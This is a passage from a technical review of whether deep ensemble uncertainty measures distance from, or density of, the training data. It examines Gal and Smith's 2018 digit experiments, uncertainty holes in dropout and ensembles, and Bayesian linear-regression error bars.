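# Deep ensemble uncertainty as a measure of distance from the training data

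## What ensemble uncertainty is and what "far from the data" can mean

A neural network returns a prediction for any input of the right format, and its confidence can be high even when the input is quite unlike its training data. Deep ensembles are a popular way to get a warning about such inputs. A developer trains several networks, called members, with the same design and data but different random starting weights, then averages their predictions. People treat the spread among the members' predictions as uncertainty.

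The claim at issue is that this spread is low where training data are plentiful and rises with distance from them. All the members have fitted the same examples, so their predictions agree near those examples. Farther away, the examples no longer determine the prediction, and each member extrapolates differently. If the claim holds, the spread would be a stand-in for the input density p(x), which is how probable an input x is under the distribution that produced the training data.

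The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes model uncertainty as inversely related to the density of the training points, and another textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), makes low confidence away from the training examples a basic requirement. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) used an ensemble's uncertainty instead of a density model of the inputs, p(x). They wanted explanations of the form "had the input been like this, the decision would have been different", and needed p(x) to keep the altered inputs realistic. For the link between uncertainty and density, they cite *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* by Gal and Smith (2018), whose test on synthetic handwritten digits used a slower and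 more exact method than an ensemble.

### Training an ensemble

The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains M networks independently, five by default, each from its own random starting weights. Each network is trained on the whole training set, shuffled into its own order, to minimise a loss such as the negative log-probability of the correct label. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' class probabilities.

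An older way to make members differ is the bootstrap, which trains each one on a random resample of the data. A resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it hurt performance, so they dropped it. Without it, members differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise attributes the spread within an ensemble entirely to randomness in training. The calculation also never compares a new input with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, concludes that the method's usefulness for unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the members respond differently to them, which users have to check empirically.

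The reason to expect ensemble members to respond differently comes from Bayesian neural networks (BNNs). A BNN has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution starts as a prior, chosen before any data arrive. Training then shifts probability toward weights that fit the data, giving the posterior. Each draw of weights from the posterior gives one function from inputs to outputs. Gal and Smith plot such functions for a toy problem. They all match the training examples, but elsewhere each takes its own, rather arbitrary value. Comparing several draws at one input therefore gives a hint about whether training data lie nearby.

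Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, comes close for small networks but does not scale to large amounts of data. MC dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and compares the results, takes little compute but is rough. An ensemble of five networks looks like a handful of posterior draws and takes only five ordinary training runs, so people treat it as a low-compute substitute for a Bayesian neural network.

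Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and the Bayesian interpretation came later. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) trace that interpretation to the finding that networks with different starting weights settle in separate regions of good solutions. Averaging them then resembles averaging over several peaks of the posterior, whereas MC dropout tends to stay near one peak. They also caution that ensembles lack the formal justification of a true sampling method. Ordinary training does nothing to make members land in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A variant that pulls each member toward its own random draw from the prior has a stronger claim to being Bayesian.

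### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might say fifty-fifty to both. Further study of a fair coin will not improve on that answer, so the uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, which a dictionary would supply. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty concerns which function is the right one, and it is the part that should rise away from the training data.

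Whether more data would remove epistemic uncertainty, as the usual explanation says, depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at 0. One example at 1 would reveal the label there, but any number of further examples at 0 would give no information about it.

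Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty cannot be a measure of unfamiliarity. They reason that with unlimited training data, the posterior collapses onto one set of weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, yet unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their example, a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed image network got worse at spotting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

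Both arguments depend on whether the training data also determine the model's behaviour away from those data. They largely do for a linear layer with few weights, but not in Young's construction. Large networks presumably fall somewhere in between, and where exactly has to be established case by case.

### Measuring disagreement

In classification, member m assigns probabilities $p_m(y \mid x)$ to the classes, and the ensemble's prediction $\bar p$ is their mean. The entropy of a set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The entropy of the mean prediction, $H(\bar p)$, is the predictive entropy. It mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. To isolate the epistemic part, subtract the members' own average entropy:

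$$I(x) = H(\bar p(\cdot \mid x)) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m(\cdot \mid x))$$

This is the ensemble's estimate of the mutual information between the label and the weights: how much the true label at x would be expected to reveal about which weights are right. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some cases with two classes and two members:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Disagreement |
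|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0 |

When both members predict (0.5, 0.5), as with the coin, predictive entropy is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and disagreement is zero. When one predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), as in the Swahili case, the mean is again (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy cannot distinguish this case from the coin. But each member's own entropy is only 0.056 nats, which leaves about 0.64 nats of disagreement.

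Mutual information stays low when the members' predictions differ but each spreads its probability across the classes, which Gillis and Trappenberg report as a known weakness of the measure. For example, two members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) prefer different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.02 nats.

The pair in which both members predict (0.99, 0.01) is more worrying for the claim about distance. Both scores are low, and they would be equally low whether the input was well within the training data or far from it. Averaging the members' predictions helps only where their errors differ. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if all the members are confident far from the data, the ensemble will be too.

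In regression each member predicts a number $\mu_m(x)$, and disagreement is the variance of those numbers around their mean:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right)^2$$

Two members that predict 3 and 5 disagree by a variance of 1. If members also estimate the noise in the output, the average of their noise variances is the aleatoric part, and adding it to the disagreement gives the total variance. The absolute size of the disagreement is not very reliable. For a simplified model that fits one dataset exactly, Young shows that the disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer sets. However, rescaling every value by the same factor doesn't change how the inputs rank, and most uses discussed here depend on the ranking.

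### Four meanings of "far"

The simplest meaning of "far from the data" is a large distance to the nearest training input. This requires a sensible way to measure distance. Liu and colleagues ask for one that reflects meaningful differences, so that two sentences are close when they mean similar things, regardless of how many words they share.

One can also measure distance in feature space, the space of internal representations that a network computes from its inputs. For images, this often works better than comparing pixels, but a network trained to separate a few classes may map quite different inputs to the same place, a problem known as feature collapse.

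A third meaning is low input density, which is the meaning Schut and colleagues need. Distance is often used as a proxy for density. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) treats greater distance to the nearest training points as a rough indication of lower density. Finally, an input can lie outside the range of the data, as in the pendulum experiments of *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), where gravitational acceleration falls outside the training range of 5 to 15 m/s².

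These senses of "far from the data" can give different answers even when the input is a single number. Suppose the training set has 200 inputs, with 99 spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 99 between 2 and 3. The other two come from a long thin tail, uniform from 3 to 103, and fall at 30 and 70. Suppose also that the network's internal representation of x levels off at 3, so the later layers receive the same representation for every larger input as they do for 3. Whether 1.5 or 90 is farther from the data then depends on which sense is used.

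| Meaning of "far" | Input 1.5 | Input 90 | Farther input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training input | about 0.5 | 20 | 90 |
| Distance in feature space | about 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Input density | 0 | 0.0001 | 1.5 |
| Range of the training inputs | inside | outside | 90 |

The distribution never produces 1.5, which lies in a gap between two clusters, but it does produce inputs like 90, though rarely. An uncertainty score that rises with distance from the nearest training example would rank 90 as more unusual than 1.5, so using that score in place of p(x) would put the two inputs in the wrong order.

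Li and colleagues point out that density also depends on the scale used to record the input. In the same example, the density at 0.01 is 0.495, almost 5,000 times the density at 90. If we record the logarithm of each input x instead, the density at each point is multiplied by x. It becomes about 0.005 at the first input and 0.009 at the second, so the second now has the higher density. For house prices or doses, where either scale is reasonable, "low density" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale.

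### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version, the detection claim, is that disagreement is higher on average for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually test it with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a distribution other than the training one, such as photographs of letters for a network trained on digits. The usual metric is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out dogs by their distance in feature space. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the AUROC was 0.537.

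Even with a good AUROC of 0.9, an ensemble gives the in-distribution input higher uncertainty than the OOD input in one pair out of ten, and the score applies only to the OOD inputs tested. AUROC also doesn't measure whether disagreement grows as inputs become less like the training data.

The distance claim is that disagreement rises steadily with distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues call the general property distance awareness. A model has it if its uncertainty score is monotonic in a suitable distance between the input and the training examples. Their argument for it comes from decision theory. If nothing is known about the labels outside the training domain, the best worst-case prediction averages the model's own prediction with equal probabilities for all classes, weighting the model's prediction by the probability that the input is inside the domain. A model that is insensitive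 to distance cannot provide that weight. A single uncertainty hole, a region far from the data where the model is confident, disproves the distance claim, even if the detection claim holds on average. Testing the distance claim requires inputs moved away from the data by known amounts.

The density claim, that disagreement can replace an estimate of p(x), is the strongest. It does not follow from the distance claim, and the inputs 1.5 and 90 are a counterexample. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as low density of training data in feature space. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) lists this among several competing definitions. It links epistemic uncertainty to density by definition, but has no bearing on whether the members of an ensemble disagree more where density is low.

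Aldomà and colleagues also raise a problem specific to classification. With M equally weighted members, disagreement cannot exceed ln M, about 1.61 nats for five, so inputs that differ greatly in how unusual they are can get similar scores. Density, by contrast, can keep falling toward zero. Under a normal distribution, it is lower at 20 standard deviations than at 10 by a factor of about 10^65, but an ensemble that has already reached maximum disagreement at the nearer point cannot give the farther one a higher score. They conclude that p(x) is a separate kind of uncertainty and needs its own model. This seems right for anyone who needs density values across the whole input space, but less clearly so for researchers like Schut and colleagues, who need a rough ordering of the candidates their search finds.

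Density is also an imperfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, so an ensemble whose uncertainty doesn't track p(x) may still detect them. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because inputs at −2 are flagged as readily as inputs at 2, although OOD inputs almost never fall at −2. A badly wrong density model, centred far to the left, reaches about 0.92.

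## The 2018 handwritten-digit experiments behind the claim

Gal and Smith wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a confident wrong answer. They included "garbage" images in this category, which look like nothing in particular but are confidently assigned to a class by a network. One hypothesis was that such inputs lie where the input density is low. If so, a classifier with good estimates of epistemic uncertainty could flag them without a separate density model, which is hard to build for images.

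Testing this requires knowing how probable each image is. Nobody knows that for real photographs or handwriting, so Gal and Smith built a dataset whose density they could calculate.

### Images with a known density

The experiments began by training a variational autoencoder (VAE) on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The VAE's encoder compresses each image into two numbers, and its decoder turns any pair of numbers into an image. The two numbers are coordinates on a plane called the latent space. Some points on the plane decode to clean digits, some to a cross between two digits, and others to smudges.

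Gal and Smith kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4 and put a small Gaussian bump on each. The bumps for each digit add up to that digit's density over the plane, and the three densities together make up the density of the whole dataset. They then discarded the original points, drew 5,000 new ones from this density and decoded them into images. These images formed the training set, which they named Manifold MNIST. "Manifold" refers to the curved two-dimensional surface that the decoder's images form within the space of all possible images.

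This procedure gives the density of points on the plane, but a classifier receives pixels. The density of an image x is an average over the plane:

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x \mid z_t)$$

Each $z_t$ is a point drawn from the known density, and $p(x \mid z_t)$ is the probability of the image under the decoder at that point. For test images from the dataset, the density on the plane correlated strongly with the density in pixel space, and the main experiment uses the density on the plane. The match is less certain far from the clusters, where the dataset has almost no images. A decoder can also stretch one part of the plane more than another, which changes the density in pixel space. This is a version of the problem with scales that Li and colleagues describe.

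### Mutual information and density under HMC

For the classifier, Gal and Smith used a Bayesian version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and sampled its weights with HMC. They then decoded a grid of equally spaced points on the plane and computed the mutual information for each decoded image. Mutual information was low where the density was high, and it rose as the density fell. They plotted it against log density and described the correlation as strong, but gave no coefficient.

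This is the only experiment in the paper that compares a model's uncertainty directly with a known density. Because HMC comes close to the exact posterior, the result is good evidence that a BNN's uncertainty can follow density.

However, the design cannot separate density from distance. Far from the clusters, the nearest bump contributes almost all of the density. If s is the width of a bump and d the distance to its centre, the log density there is roughly a constant minus d²/(2s²). An uncertainty score that depended only on distance would therefore produce much the same plot. Separating the two would require a dataset in which they differ, such as one with a few isolated examples in a long tail.

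With three classes, mutual information also cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.1 nats, so it must stop tracking density somewhere far from the bumps.

Finally, every image on the grid comes from the decoder, so the grid covers only a two-dimensional surface. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and almost any random change to them leaves that surface. For those directions the evidence comes from adversarial attacks. When Gal and Smith altered images to fool an ordinary LeNet, the density of the images fell on average, even while they still resembled the original digits. They then attacked the HMC model, drawing a new network from it for every step of the attack. These are the shares of test images whose label changed:

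| Largest allowed change per pixel | HMC, attack | HMC, random noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack affected the HMC model only slightly more than random noise of the same size did. At the larger limit, the average predictive entropy on attacked images was 0.59 for the HMC model but only 0.03 for the ordinary network, which was almost certain of its wrong answers. So HMC's uncertainty rose in at least some directions off the surface. The HMC model was also much more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary network, which partly explains why the attack and the noise had similar effects on it.

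### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar ones

Some points on the plane decode to images that could be either of two digits. Predictive entropy is high for these images however similar they are to the training data, so Gal and Smith used mutual information instead. A companion paper, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018), tested the difference between the two measures by blending pairs of images in two ways.

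A pixel blend averages the brightness of each pixel, so the halfway image shows two faint digits on top of each other, unlike any normal handwriting. A latent blend averages the two images' positions in an autoencoder's latent space and decodes the result, which gives something closer to a carelessly written digit. Predictive entropy was high wherever the class was ambiguous in both kinds of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent blend but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel blend. The halfway images for 3,000 randomly chosen test images from different classes showed the same pattern.

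This result supports the detection claim, since mutual information identified the blends that resemble nothing in the training set. It gives less support to the density claim. The experiment did not measure density, but a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is presumably rarer than a clear 4. If so, density fell along the latent blends while mutual information barely changed.

Smith and Gal also explain that mutual information is, to a first approximation, equal to a simpler measure, the variance of the predicted probabilities summed over the classes. For two members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), both measures come to 0.02. For (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the summed variance is 0.48 and mutual information is 0.64, so the approximation is rough when members disagree strongly.

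### Uncertainty holes

Both papers also examined MC dropout, this time on the real MNIST images. They again used a VAE to map a two-dimensional latent space. The VAE decoded each point into an image, the classifier ran on that image, and the point was shaded by the resulting mutual information.

Dropout's map looked reasonable close to the data. Farther out it had holes where mutual information was near zero although the decoded images were nonsense. Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC point by point and found that the two correlated overall, but that HMC's mutual information was well above zero in the holes. They also searched for confident predictions far from the training points and found garbage images that the dropout network assigned to a digit with high probability.

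Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout's tendency to stay near one peak of the posterior. They proposed using an ensemble of dropout networks with different random starting weights, hoping each would settle near a different peak. Even a small ensemble covered some of the holes. Gal and Smith found the same and report that the ensemble's mutual information came closer to HMC's "to a certain extent". An ensemble of four dropout networks was also somewhat harder to attack than a single one. At the smaller of two limits, the attack changed the label of 26% of MNIST images for the ensemble, compared with 37% for the single network. At the larger limit, the figures were 79% and 91%.

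The appendix of Gal and Smith's paper has one more map, for what "deep ensemble" normally means: an ensemble of ordinary networks without dropout at prediction time. This map has larger gaps than the one for the dropout ensemble.

Chance agreement can hardly explain large regions of low mutual information. Suppose that, far from the data, each member confidently predicted one of the ten digits at random. Three members would all predict the same digit at 1 in 100 points, and five members at 1 in 10,000. A large region of low mutual information therefore means that the members extrapolate in similar ways there, or that each of them spreads its probability over several digits. The second happens at least with dropout. Smith and Gal point out large regions far from the training data where a dropout network has high predictive entropy but low mutual information.

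There is also some evidence that different uncertainty measures share blind spots. *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the latent-space experiment with MC dropout and with its own method, and both missed the nonsense images from the same corner of the plane. The paper suggests that some inputs may be hard for any of the recent uncertainty measures to detect. If so, an ensemble with more members of the same design will still miss some of them.

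### Cats and dogs

Both papers also used photographs of cats and dogs, which are far more complex than digits. The task was to tell adversarial images from other images by the model's uncertainty.

Smith and Gal used a ResNet, a much deeper image network, with dropout only in the part they retrained. Across three attacks at two strengths, mutual information distinguished adversarial images from natural ones with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73. The AUROC for predictive entropy was between 0.05 and 0.48, which is worse than chance, because the model was often more confident about the adversarial images. An attack lowers the entropy by pushing the prediction toward a single class. The lower entropy also limits mutual information, which can never exceed it.

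Gal and Smith used a different network, a variant of VGG13, to compare one dropout network with an ensemble of five. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.63 for the single network and 0.77 for the ensemble. When they counted only attacks that changed the predicted label, the figures were 0.61 and 0.74.

That is a useful improvement, but these experiments test the detection of images designed to fool a network. They don't directly show whether uncertainty follows density, because nobody knows the density of a cat photograph. The five members were again dropout networks, and the comparison does not include an ensemble of ordinary networks.

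### The paper and its later citation

In 2021, Schut and colleagues wrote that Gal and Smith had shown empirically that epistemic uncertainty is negatively correlated with p(x) for "Bayesian neural networks implemented using deep ensembles". The 2018 results on digits, model by model, were as follows:

| Model | Images | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN sampled with HMC | Manifold MNIST | Known density | Strong negative correlation |
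| One dropout network | MNIST | HMC | Correlated, with holes far from the data |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | MNIST | HMC | Fewer holes |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | MNIST | Dropout ensemble | Larger gaps |

Most of the citation is accurate. Gal and Smith reported an empirical negative correlation between epistemic uncertainty and density in a Bayesian neural network. But they sampled that network with HMC rather than implementing it as a deep ensemble. They used ensembles of dropout networks as a partial fix for dropout, and judged them against HMC rather than the density. The only result for ordinary deep ensembles is an unfavourable map in the appendix.

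Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so loose wording is more likely than a misunderstanding. HMC produces an ensemble in a broad sense, since it yields a collection of networks whose predictions one averages, and Gal and Smith describe an ideal BNN as defining an infinite ensemble. But Schut and colleagues used ordinary deep ensembles in their own experiments, and readers will naturally take the citation as evidence for those.

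Whether the difference matters depends on how closely an ensemble imitates the posterior. In the linear model that Young analyses, the ensemble's disagreement is the exact Bayesian variance multiplied by a constant, so the ensemble ranks inputs in the same order as the true posterior. A correlation found with HMC would therefore also hold for the ensemble. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, and Smith and Gal warn that even an ensemble of dropout networks may not capture the true posterior. The larger gaps on the MNIST map suggest that an ordinary ensemble can change the ranking as well as the scale.

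### What the theorem assumes

Gal and Smith also proved a theorem, which one might hope would supply the general link that the experiments lack. It concerns a classifier with two classes whose output varies continuously with its input. They choose a small number ε, such as 0.1, and call a prediction confident if its probability is below ε or above 1 − ε. The theorem has four premises:

1. No training input carries both labels.
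2. The model fits its data perfectly: every network in the posterior gives probability 1 to the correct label of every training input.
3. The model has the right invariances. If a transformation, such as shifting an image sideways, never changes the true label, it never changes the prediction either. The proof can then treat all transformed copies of the training inputs as training inputs.
4. Around each training input there is a small ball within which the model predicts that input's label confidently. Outside all of these balls, mutual information is higher than H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probability ε.

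From these premises they prove that the model has no adversarial examples. An input inside a ball gets the same confident, correct label as the training input at the centre. For an input outside all the balls, mutual information is above H(ε). Predictive entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so it is also above H(ε), and the predicted probability lies between ε and 1 − ε. The model is therefore not confident about that input, so the input does not count as adversarial. With ε = 0.1, mutual information outside the balls must exceed 0.33 nats, nearly half the maximum for two classes.

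Gal and Smith's proof assumes that uncertainty rises away from the data but does not explain why it would. This assumption is the proof's fourth premise and part of their definition of an "idealised BNN". They acknowledge that the definition cannot hold for every architecture and that they have not proved that such a network exists. Some models, they add, may become uncertain too slowly as inputs move away from the data, or not at all. They ran the HMC experiments to test whether real networks come close to the definition.

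The third premise is also hard to check. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that checking it would mean verifying that the architecture respects every symmetry of the data. Gal and Smith concede that the relevant transformations are very difficult even to define for real data.

Even if a network met all four premises, its uncertainty might not track density. The theorem requires only that uncertainty stay above a threshold outside the balls, so it could be constant there or fall with distance.

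Gal and Smith also illustrate the difference between density and distance from the training data with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Points on the inner sphere belong to one class and points on the outer sphere to the other, and the data are spread evenly over both. Gal and Smith explain that an ideal BNN with no special invariances would be confident only near its training points, and would give the two classes nearly equal probabilities on the rest of each sphere. Those other points are exactly as probable as the training points, so the uncertainty there reflects distance from the training points, not density. If the model has a built-in assumption that rotation never changes the label, one training point per sphere is enough to make it confident even on the opposite side of the sphere. Its uncertainty then matches the density but no longer follows ordinary distance.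 Whether an ideal BNN's uncertainty tracks density or distance therefore depends on the invariances its designer builds in.

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, ran this example using logistic regression on the squared inputs, a model simple enough for accurate posterior sampling, with 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. They searched the spheres for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability. For a single fitted model, that probability was 0.999. Averaging over posterior samples reduced it to 0.558, while the average probability of the correct class on ordinary points was still 0.976. An ensemble of 1,000 models, each fitted to a bootstrap resample of the data, reduced it only to 0.961. A second bootstrap ensemble gave the wrong class a probability of 0.957 at the same points, so the error came from the training method rather than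 from one particular set of models.

Carbone and colleagues' explanation is that resampling makes models vary along the surface on which the data lie, but adversarial changes mostly point away from that surface, where nothing has made the models differ. A standard deep ensemble does not resample the data, so the result does not transfer directly. But random starting weights would not have made these models differ either, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which every member would reach.

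### Later tests

Four later studies come close to repeating the density test with a plain deep ensemble, but each lacks part of it.

*Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) has the most similar set-up. It again uses three MNIST digits and a two-dimensional latent space, but its ensemble consists of decoders instead of classifiers. Each batch of training images updates one randomly chosen decoder, and the uncertainty at a point is the spread of the decoders' pixel values, averaged over the image. This uncertainty generally grew with distance from the encoded training images, which gives the distance claim some support. However, a decoder takes only two numbers as input, while a digit classifier takes 784, so a two-dimensional map leaves out most of the directions in which the classifier could fail.

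For ensembles of classifiers, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, plotted mutual information against a density score on two real datasets. On Adult, which contains census records, mutual information rose sharply as the score fell. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the trend was the same but bumpier. Their ensemble combined seven different kinds of model, including nearest neighbours, decision-tree methods and two neural networks, so its members would be expected to differ much more than networks of one design. The researchers also had to learn the density score, because the true density of census records is unknown. The network that supplies the score can also learn to imitate the ensemble's predictions, so the score and the mutual information may not be fully independent.

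D'Angelo and Henning (2021) report a less favourable result in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Like Gal and Smith, they used HMC, on inputs drawn from a known mixture of two Gaussians. For a small network with ReLU units, the most common kind, disagreement among networks sampled from the posterior did not reflect the density of the inputs. It reflected the density much better for networks with less common units, as the theory of very wide networks explains. In another experiment, two priors on the weights of the same network both led to a good fit to the data but to very different uncertainty away from it.

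Gal and Smith had written from experience that uncertainty increases far from the data for deep ReLU networks. The two HMC results do not strictly contradict each other, since one concerns a convolutional classifier on decoded digits and the other concerns small regression networks on raw coordinates. But they show that accurate inference is not enough to make uncertainty increase far from the data. The correlation on Manifold MNIST seems likely to depend partly on the choice of LeNet and its prior, though one dataset is too little to tell how much.

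Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) report the clearest positive result with a known density in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*. They generated images of 2 × 2 pixels, where each pixel's brightness x, between 0 and 1, independently follows the density 6x(1 − x). An image's density is the product of its four pixel densities, which is about 5.1 when all four pixels are mid-grey and falls to zero as any pixel approaches black or white. They trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 images, using a fast approximation to the posterior, and evaluated it on 3,000 images from an even grid. On average, uncertainty fell as density rose, and they describe the two as approximately inversely proportional.

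Here too, low density coincides with distance, because the improbable images are near the edges of the range. The label was a weighted sum of the four pixels plus noise. Ordinary linear regression would fit such data well, and its uncertainty also grows as inputs move away from the centre of the training data.

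## Linear regression, where the link to data density can be derived

Ancell and colleagues designed their four-pixel experiment to check a law from the 1990s, that the uncertainty of a Bayesian regression model is approximately inversely proportional to the density of its training inputs. They took the law from Qazaz's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian error bars for regression* (1996). *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), by Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, derives it to give a theoretical basis for the intuition that error bars are small near the training data and large elsewhere. The paper's models are simple enough that we can see which properties the law depends on.

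### The variance formula

The models are linear in their weights, though not necessarily in the input. The designer fixes m features $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_m(x)$, such as powers of x or bumps at different positions. The prediction is a weighted sum of them:

$$y(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\phi_j(x)$$

Training adjusts only the weights. Suppose that the prior on each weight is a normal distribution with variance 1/α, and that the labels contain normal noise with variance σ². The posterior is then also normal, and the variance of the prediction due to uncertain weights is exactly

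$$v(x) = \phi(x)^{\top} A^{-1} \phi(x), \qquad A = \alpha I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

This v(x) is the disagreement that an unlimited number of draws from the posterior would show. The matrix A summarises where the N training inputs lie in feature space, so the formula compares a new input with the training inputs directly, which an ensemble never does. The formula does not use the training labels. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) builds on it to estimate the uncertainty of large language models.

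Williams and colleagues worked out how a single training point changes v(x). At that point, v(x) falls from its prior value to less than the noise variance. For example, with a prior variance of 100 and a noise variance of 1, it falls to 100/101, or about 0.99. The dip around the point is wider when the prior correlates outputs over greater distances between inputs. If the prior treats the output at x as uncorrelated with the output at every training input, v(x) keeps its prior value.

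Adding training data never raises v(x). The variance calculated from any one training point is therefore an upper limit on the variance calculated from all of them, and *An Upper Bound on the Bayesian Error Bars for Generalized Linear Regression* (1997) uses this to derive a bound that is easy to compute from individual points. Williams and colleagues also show that the average of v(x) over the training inputs is at most σ²m/N.

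These results guarantee low uncertainty at the training inputs, but they do not guarantee the high uncertainty elsewhere that is needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Counting points in bins

The link to density is easiest to see with bins. Divide the input space into boxes that do not overlap, and let each feature equal 1 inside its own box and 0 outside. The model then learns one number per bin, roughly the average label of the training points in it. All the off-diagonal entries of A are zero, and the variance in a bin with n points is

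$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha + n/\sigma^2}$$

With a very weak prior, α is close to zero and this becomes σ²/n, the ordinary variance of an average of n noisy measurements. If the bin has volume u, the histogram estimate of the density inside it is $\hat p(x) = n/(Nu)$. Substituting for n gives

$$v(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\,\hat p(x)\,u}$$

So for bins of equal size, variance is inversely proportional to the estimated density.

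With α and σ² set to 1, a bin with 99 points has a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, and one with 9 points has a variance of 0.1. Every empty bin has a variance of 1, whether it is next to the data or a thousand bins away. The variance can therefore be used to rank inputs by density where there is data, but not to rank empty bins by their distance from it.

The variance also depends on the choice of bins. In the earlier example of two clusters and a thin tail, bins of width 1 would put the inputs 1.5 (in the gap) and 90 (in the tail) in empty bins, so both would have a variance of 1. If the designer makes the whole tail a single bin, that bin contains two points and the variance at 90 drops to 1/3. The two inputs are then ordered correctly, but only because the designer knew about the tail.

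An ensemble would add sampling error even if its members were exact posterior draws. If one bin held twice as many points as another, the variance of the predictions from five draws, under a weak prior, would put the two bins in the wrong order about 26% of the time. If it held ten times as many, the error rate would be about 2%. A small ensemble can therefore reliably detect only large differences in density, even in the model that suits the law best.

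### From bins to other features

To extend the result to other features, Williams and colleagues used the fact that a linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels $t_i$:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i(x)\,t_i$$

If the prior is negligible, the variance of this weighted sum of labels is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. In the bin model, each of the n labels in the bin then has weight 1/n and all other labels have weight 0, so the variance is σ² × n × (1/n)² = σ²/n, as before.

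With many training points, the weights can be described by a smooth curve K(x, z), called the effective kernel. It shows how much the prediction at x depends on labels near another input z. Where the data are dense, many points share this influence, so each label gets a weight of about $K(x, x_i)/(N p(x_i))$. Squaring and adding these weights gives

$$v(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\int \frac{K(x,z)^2}{p(z)}\,dz \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,V(x)}, \qquad \frac{1}{V(x)} = \int K(x,z)^2\,dz$$

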